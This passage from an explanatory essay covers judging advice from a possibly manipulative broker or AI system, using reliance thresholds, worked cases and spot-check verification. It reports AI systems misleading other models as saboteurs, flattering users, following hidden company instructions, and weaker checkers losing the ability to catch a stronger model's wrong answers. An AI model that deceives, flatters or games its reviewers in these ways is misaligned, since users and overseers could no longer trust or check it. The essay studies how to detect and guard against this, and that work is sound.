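| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 78% | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 58% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
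| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 28% | −0.07 | −0.06 |

Grok 4 Fast could solve nearly every puzzle alone, but its scores imply that it solved only about a quarter of them when a saboteur advised it. Its ability to solve the puzzles did not protect it from bad advice. Players that followed bad advice on puzzles they could have solved tended to reason less than when they played alone.

These results cover only five models from 2025 and ten small puzzles, so they are a weak guide to which system to choose today. Telling the agent about the broker's fee still seems worthwhile, since a warning helped Gemini a great deal and did not make the others perform worse. The engineer could also ask the agent for its own view of the shares before she shows it the broker's case.

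### Changing one detail

An AI system has no savings to inspect, but a client can repeat a question with one detail changed, as in the inbox test described earlier. Akbulut and colleagues did something similar by changing Gemini's instructions, and the study of wealthy and struggling users did it by changing who the client was.

To test for flattery, the engineer could mention in 50 fresh conversations, with the system's memory turned off, that she is inclined to sell the shares, and in 50 others that she is inclined to keep them. Suppose, with invented figures, that the system recommends selling 40 times in the first set and 25 in the second. That gap of 30 percentage points is more than three times its standard error of about 9 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Her inclination has no bearing on whether the firm will keep its contract, so she should stop mentioning it. Reliably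 detecting a gap of 10 points would take nearly 400 conversations of each kind.

To test whether an AI system is loyal to a company, an investor could ask it about one of the company's funds twice, once with the company's name and once without, keeping the fees and past returns the same. Different advice would be suspicious but not conclusive, because the name may give the system relevant information, such as the company's record of looking after clients' money.

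The method cannot reveal a bias that affects every version of the question equally. If the company has instructed its system never to recommend savings accounts, changing the engineer's mood will not reveal that instruction. She could put the question to another company's system, which should have different instructions, though both may have been trained on the same sources. Asking one system 50 times and getting matching answers adds almost nothing to the first answer, just as the guru's followers add almost nothing to the guru's opinion.

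An AI adviser's track record can be misleading. An investor could quickly test the system on old questions about shares, but its training data may include what happened next. To rule this out, she would need to ask about events from after its training, with its internet access turned off. The company may also replace the model, and the old model's record may not apply to the new one.

Asking the system repeated questions has one advantage over testing the broker, who might guess what she was doing. A system that starts each conversation afresh sees only one version of the question, so it cannot keep its answers consistent by remembering what it told her before.

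## Deciding how far to rely on the advice

After all these checks, the engineer won't know for certain what her broker wants, but she still has to decide. How sure she needs to be depends on how much she could gain or lose.

### The reliance threshold

For this decision, call an adviser manipulative if he would give the same advice even if he thought it was bad for the client. Let *p* be the probability that the broker is manipulative, *B* the engineer's average gain from following an honest broker, and *L* her average loss from following a manipulative one. Compared with ignoring him, following his advice is worth

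*(1 − p) × B − p × L*

This is above zero only if *p* is below *B/(B + L)*, the reliance threshold. The threshold is 50 per cent if she could lose as much as she could gain, and 10 per cent if she could lose nine times as much.

The sociologist Coleman gets the same rule in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems* by treating trust as a bet. In one of his examples, a Norwegian shipowner telephones the London bank Hambros and asks for £200,000 within half an hour, because a shipyard in Amsterdam won't release his ship without it. The manager arranges the payment within minutes, with no contract. If the manager expected the shipowner's future business to bring in £10,000 (an invented figure), he needed to be more than 95 per cent sure that the shipowner would repay. Doctors use a rule of the same form to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, as Djulbegovic,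 Hozo and colleagues (2018) explain in *The threshold model revisited*.

*B* and *L* have to be averages, because a broker's honesty doesn't determine whether a particular piece of advice is right. *B* can even be negative. The Canadian advisers who bought the same poor funds as their clients were probably honest, but their clients would have done better to ignore them.

### A worked case

All the figures in this case are invented. Suppose an honest broker's advice would save the engineer 10,000 dollars on average, by getting her out of the shares before they fall. A manipulative broker's advice would cost her 40,000 dollars, half from selling shares that then rise and half from putting the proceeds into an expensive product he recommends. Her threshold is 10,000 divided by 50,000, or 20 per cent.

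Leave the Friday deadline aside for now, so that her estimate starts at the base rate of 10 per cent. This is below the threshold, and following the advice is worth 5,000 dollars on average. But she can first find out whether the broker is selling his own shares in the firm. (Assume that he also has much of his savings there, so that the same advice would suit them both.) Say that 80 per cent of honest brokers would be selling, and 20 per cent of manipulative ones. Out of 100 brokers:

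| | Honest | Manipulative | Chance that he is manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Follows his own advice** | 72 | 2 | 2.7% |
| **Does not follow it** | 18 | 8 | 31% |

If he is selling too, she should follow the advice. If he isn't, she should not follow it in full, but she could try a smaller version. Suppose she sells 40 per cent of the shares and puts the money in a savings account. She then gets 40 per cent of the benefit, or 4,000 dollars. If the broker is manipulative, she loses 8,000 dollars on the shares and nothing on his product. The threshold for this trial is 4,000 divided by 12,000, or 33 per cent, so the trial is acceptable even when the full sale is not:

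| Average gain, in dollars | Chance of 2.7% | Chance of 10% | Chance of 31% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sell everything and buy the product** | 8,650 | 5,000 | −5,380 |
| **Sell 40% and keep the cash** | 3,680 | 2,800 | 310 |
| **Do nothing** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 31 per cent, the trial is only just worthwhile. Coleman's rule assumes that people neither like nor dislike risk, which is probably not true of someone with most of her savings at stake. Djulbegovic and colleagues adjust for this by multiplying the possible harm by a number that reflects how much the patient minds it. If losing a dollar matters more than about 1.13 times as much to the engineer as gaining one, she should refuse the trial as well.

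The Friday deadline raised her estimate to 25 per cent, so she should no longer sell everything on the broker's word, although the trial would still be worth 1,000 dollars on average. If she then learns that he is selling his own shares, her estimate falls to about 8 per cent and she can follow the advice in full. If he is keeping them, it rises to 57 per cent and she should refuse even the trial.

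### What a check is worth, and what refusing costs

If the engineer refuses every broker who doesn't follow his own advice, she turns away 26 of the 100 in the table. Eight of them are manipulative, so she avoids losing 320,000 dollars. But the other 18 are honest, and refusing them means giving up 180,000 dollars. The check is worth 140,000 dollars over the 100 cases, or an average of 1,400 dollars per case.

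A client who refused all 100 brokers would avoid 400,000 dollars in losses but give up 900,000 in gains. Refusing feels safer because she doesn't see the gains she missed. But if the broker is right about the contract, she loses money by keeping her shares, just as a patient who distrusts a good doctor goes without treatment.

A check is worth making only if some result would change the decision. If the engineer had started with a 3 per cent chance that her broker was manipulative, learning that he was keeping his own shares would raise it only to 11 per cent, and she would still follow his advice. If she had started at 60 per cent, learning that he was selling would lower it only to 27 per cent, and she would still refuse to sell everything. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, give doctors two thresholds for this reason. Doctors should withhold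 treatment below the lower threshold, treat above the upper one, and test only in between. For the engineer's choice between selling everything and doing nothing, the check is useful if her starting estimate is between about 6 and 50 per cent. If the check cost 500 dollars, that range would shrink to between about 7 and 47 per cent.

### Lowering the possible loss

Shrinking a commitment does not by itself make it a better bet. If the engineer sold 40 per cent of her shares and put the proceeds into the broker's product, she could gain 4,000 dollars or lose 16,000, and her threshold would still be 20 per cent. The trial had a higher threshold because it left out the product, which accounted for half of the possible loss and none of the benefit. A client should look for parts of the advice like this, which she can drop while giving up little of the benefit. Limiting the stakes still helps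 someone who could not recover from losing everything.

She can also prefer steps that she can undo. If she sells listed shares, she can buy them back, though she may have to pay more, while a product with a heavy exit charge could tie up her money for years. Being able to undo a step helps only if she notices in time that something is wrong. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that rolling back an AI agent requires a clearly defined safe state to return to, which may not exist once the agent has taken irreversible actions. An emergency switch that shuts the agent down automatically is also limited, because someone has to specify in advance which events will trigger it.

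Waiting gives her time to check, but it can reduce her gain if the advice is urgent. With the same figures as before and a base rate of 10 per cent, it is worth waiting to see what the broker does with his own shares if the delay costs her less than about 1,900 of the 10,000 dollars she stands to gain. She can ask him what she would lose by waiting a week, and if he can't explain it, the deadline is a poor reason to hurry.

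### What a trial can teach

A small trial limits the damage, but a good result may show very little about the adviser's aims. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models advisers whose motives are uncertain and who become credible by repeatedly giving accurate information or useful service. An adviser may do this for years and then exploit his reputation when he has enough to gain. Suppose the broker could make 500 dollars by misleading the engineer about a small sale, but expects to make 5,000 if he waits until she trusts him with the rest. A patient manipulator would give good advice about the small sale. If 95 per cent of honest brokers and 90 per cent of manipulative ones do well in the trial, a good result lowers her estimate of the chance that he is manipulative only from 10 per cent to 9.5.

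The prospect of larger decisions can still keep a self-interested person honest for a while. In Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay's *Starting small to communicate* (2020), an adviser and a client make a series of decisions together. When their interests may conflict sharply, the best arrangement for both starts with small stakes and increases them. The larger the possible conflict, the smaller the first stakes should be and the faster they should grow. However, it is the client who may have a hidden bias here, so the engineer can't use this model to plan how quickly to trust her broker. If the same incentives apply to him, he is most dangerous when she makes her largest decision, because he then has the most to gain and no larger decision to wait for. Even after several good results, she should not stake more on one piece of advice than she can afford to lose.

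### Claims that are easier to check than to find

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while, but anyone can check that 89 and 97 do. When a client can check an adviser's answer this easily, he doesn't need to know how the adviser found it or what the adviser wants. Computer scientists have extended the idea to interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, which chooses what to check.

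Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when a person could judge an AI system's claim in this way without following its reasoning. They require the following:

1. The claim, and any records it refers to, stay the same throughout the review.
2. If the claim is false, each check has a known minimum chance of exposing it, whatever the adviser answers.
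3. The client has a known minimum chance of carrying out each check correctly, even if the adviser presents his answers confusingly.
4. These minimum chances hold whatever happened in the earlier checks.

The client also decides beforehand how much evidence she needs, and rejects the claim as soon as a check fails.

The main example is an AI system that claims to have drawn up a conference schedule without clashes. Before asking it anything, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. She then picks requirements at random and checks each against the records. She doesn't need to know how the system built the schedule, and the system can't steer her away from a clash.

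This can take many checks. If the list has 100 requirements and the schedule breaks only one, each random draw has a 1 per cent chance of picking that one. Suppose the organiser carries out 90 per cent of her checks correctly and wants at most a 5 per cent chance of accepting a bad schedule. She would need more than 300 passed checks, so she would do better to go through the whole list once. But if any bad schedule would break at least 30 of the 100 requirements, she would need only 10.

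Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, find a related limit for computations that rely on many human judgements. They show that a verifier can rely on spot checks if the answer would stay the same even with a few judgements wrong. They also cite a proof that no such method works for every computation. If the answer depends on every judgement being right, the verifier may have to check them all. A client should therefore be wary of a long argument in which each step depends on the one before. She can more easily spot-check an argument that rests on many separate facts and whose conclusion would still hold if a few of them were wrong.

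Several small checks can also be more reliable than one complete check. In another of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an AI system claims to have multiplied two 20-by-20 tables of numbers. The client could redo the whole multiplication, but she might make a mistake. She could instead pick some columns at random and add them together in the claimed answer. She would then add the same columns of the second table, multiply the first table by that sum, and compare the two results. A wrong answer fails this check at least half the time. Under the researchers' assumptions about human error, five such checks would let through at most 3.3 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 6.2 per cent for redoing the multiplication once. These figures depend on how hard the researchers assume each task is, and nobody has tested the method on people.

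Each additional check also makes it more likely that a true claim will fail one, because an honest adviser may answer badly or the client may make a mistake. If a true claim passes each check 98 per cent of the time, it passes all of five checks 90 per cent of the time, but all of 20 checks only 67 per cent.

The engineer can't use this method to check the claim that her shares will fall, because no list of facts would settle it today. She could use it on the broker's track record. If he shows her 100 past recommendations, she can pick ten at random and compare them with the dated letters he sent to clients at the time. If all ten match, that is good evidence that he didn't falsify a large part of the list, but it doesn't show whether he left any recommendations out.

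### When the capability gap grows

A more capable adviser can do more good and more harm, so a wider gap in capability doesn't always call for less reliance. If *B* and *L* both double, the threshold stays the same, though a mistake costs twice as much. If *L* grows faster, the threshold falls. With a possible gain of 20,000 dollars and a possible loss of 400,000, the threshold is below 5 per cent, and the engineer should refuse a broker with a 10 per cent chance of being manipulative. If *B* grows faster, the threshold rises, and she can rely on the adviser more than before.

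It does make the checks less useful, because a more skilled manipulator passes more of them. Suppose that 80 per cent of honest brokers still follow their own advice, but that manipulative ones increasingly learn to do so as well. With the original gain of 10,000 dollars and loss of 40,000:

| Manipulative brokers who pass | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a failure | Value of the check, in dollars |
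|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 2.7% | 31% | 1,400 |
| **50%** | 6.5% | 22% | 200 |
| **70%** | 8.9% | 14% | 0 |
| **80%** | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The check becomes useless once 55 per cent of manipulative brokers pass it, even though honest brokers still pass much more often. Beyond that point, a failed check no longer raises her estimate that the broker is manipulative above the 20 per cent threshold, so she would follow the advice whether the broker passed or failed.

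Zhang and colleagues' simulations with AI models suggest how quickly this can happen. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered questions, and a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, challenged the answers and decided whether to accept them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Haiku accepted 66.9 per cent of the answers that were right from the start and 14.9 per cent of those that were wrong, so its acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 4.5. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25.0 per cent of the right answers and 32.1 per cent of the wrong ones, a multiplier of about 0.8. The reversal could be due to chance, but Haiku's approval had clearly lost most of its value. With GPT-5.5 answering and Gemini 3.1 Pro checking, the multiplier on the same exam was about 2. Neither checker followed the strict procedure described above, so these results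 don't show how well that procedure would work.

An adviser's reputation for ability can also give him more freedom to serve himself. In Schottmüller's *Too good to be truthful* (2016), a client repeatedly consults an adviser who earns a bonus for recommending one of several options, usually not the best one for her. A few bad results could get him fired if she doubts his competence, so he has a reason to advise her well. If she is convinced that he is competent, she blames bad results on luck.

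Suppose that a competent broker who tries his best is right 60 per cent of the time and an incompetent one 30 per cent. After three bad calls, a client who started out thinking her broker equally likely to be competent or incompetent will be 84 per cent sure that he is incompetent. A client who started out 99 per cent sure that he was competent will still be 95 per cent sure.

Schottmüller's example is Jack Grubman, a prominent financial analyst whom the American securities regulator banned from the industry for life in 2003. In Schottmüller's account, Grubman recommended AT&T's shares as part of a plan to get his children into a sought-after preschool. A year after the ban, a company hired him as a consultant and its share price rose, so investors apparently still believed in his ability. In the model, a client protects herself by sometimes firing an adviser after a bad result even though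 she still thinks he is competent. She will lose some good advisers this way, but if she never fired an adviser she thought competent, one with a strong reputation would have little reason to put her interests first.

### Common errors

A client can easily count one piece of evidence several times. Suppose that the broker sets a short deadline, sounds impatient and has no time to put his reasons in writing, and that each is three times as likely if he is manipulative as if he is honest. If the engineer multiplies all three ratios, her estimate of the chance that he is manipulative rises from 10 per cent to 75 per cent. But an honest broker in a fast-moving market would probably do all three. If they always occur together, they count as one piece of evidence, and her estimate should rise only to 25 per cent.

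A possible harm can also be counted twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn doctors about doing this when the event a treatment should prevent is also part of the definition of the disease. The engineer would make a similar mistake if she raised *p* because she could lose 40,000 dollars, a loss already included in *L*. She should raise *p* only if large sums attract more manipulative brokers or tempt honest ones to manipulate.

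People also tend to check advice only when they dislike it. Suppose that 8 of the 10 manipulative brokers and 45 of the 90 honest ones tell the engineer what she wants to hear. Among these brokers, 15 per cent are manipulative, compared with about 4 per cent of the others. If she asks only the others what they do with their own shares, a bad answer raises her estimate to just 15 per cent, which is below her threshold. The same answer from a broker whose advice she welcomed would raise it to 42 per cent. This habit is more dangerous when the adviser is an AI system that has learned to flatter its users.

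Finally, a passed check applies to one claim at one time. The broker's firm may change how it pays him, and a company may replace the model behind its AI adviser. In Zhang and colleagues' protocol, even a revised answer needs a new review. Suppose an AI system offers ten wrong answers in turn, revising each one after the client rejects it, and each review has a 5 per cent chance of letting a wrong answer through. If the reviews are independent, the client has about a 40 per cent chance of accepting one of the ten.
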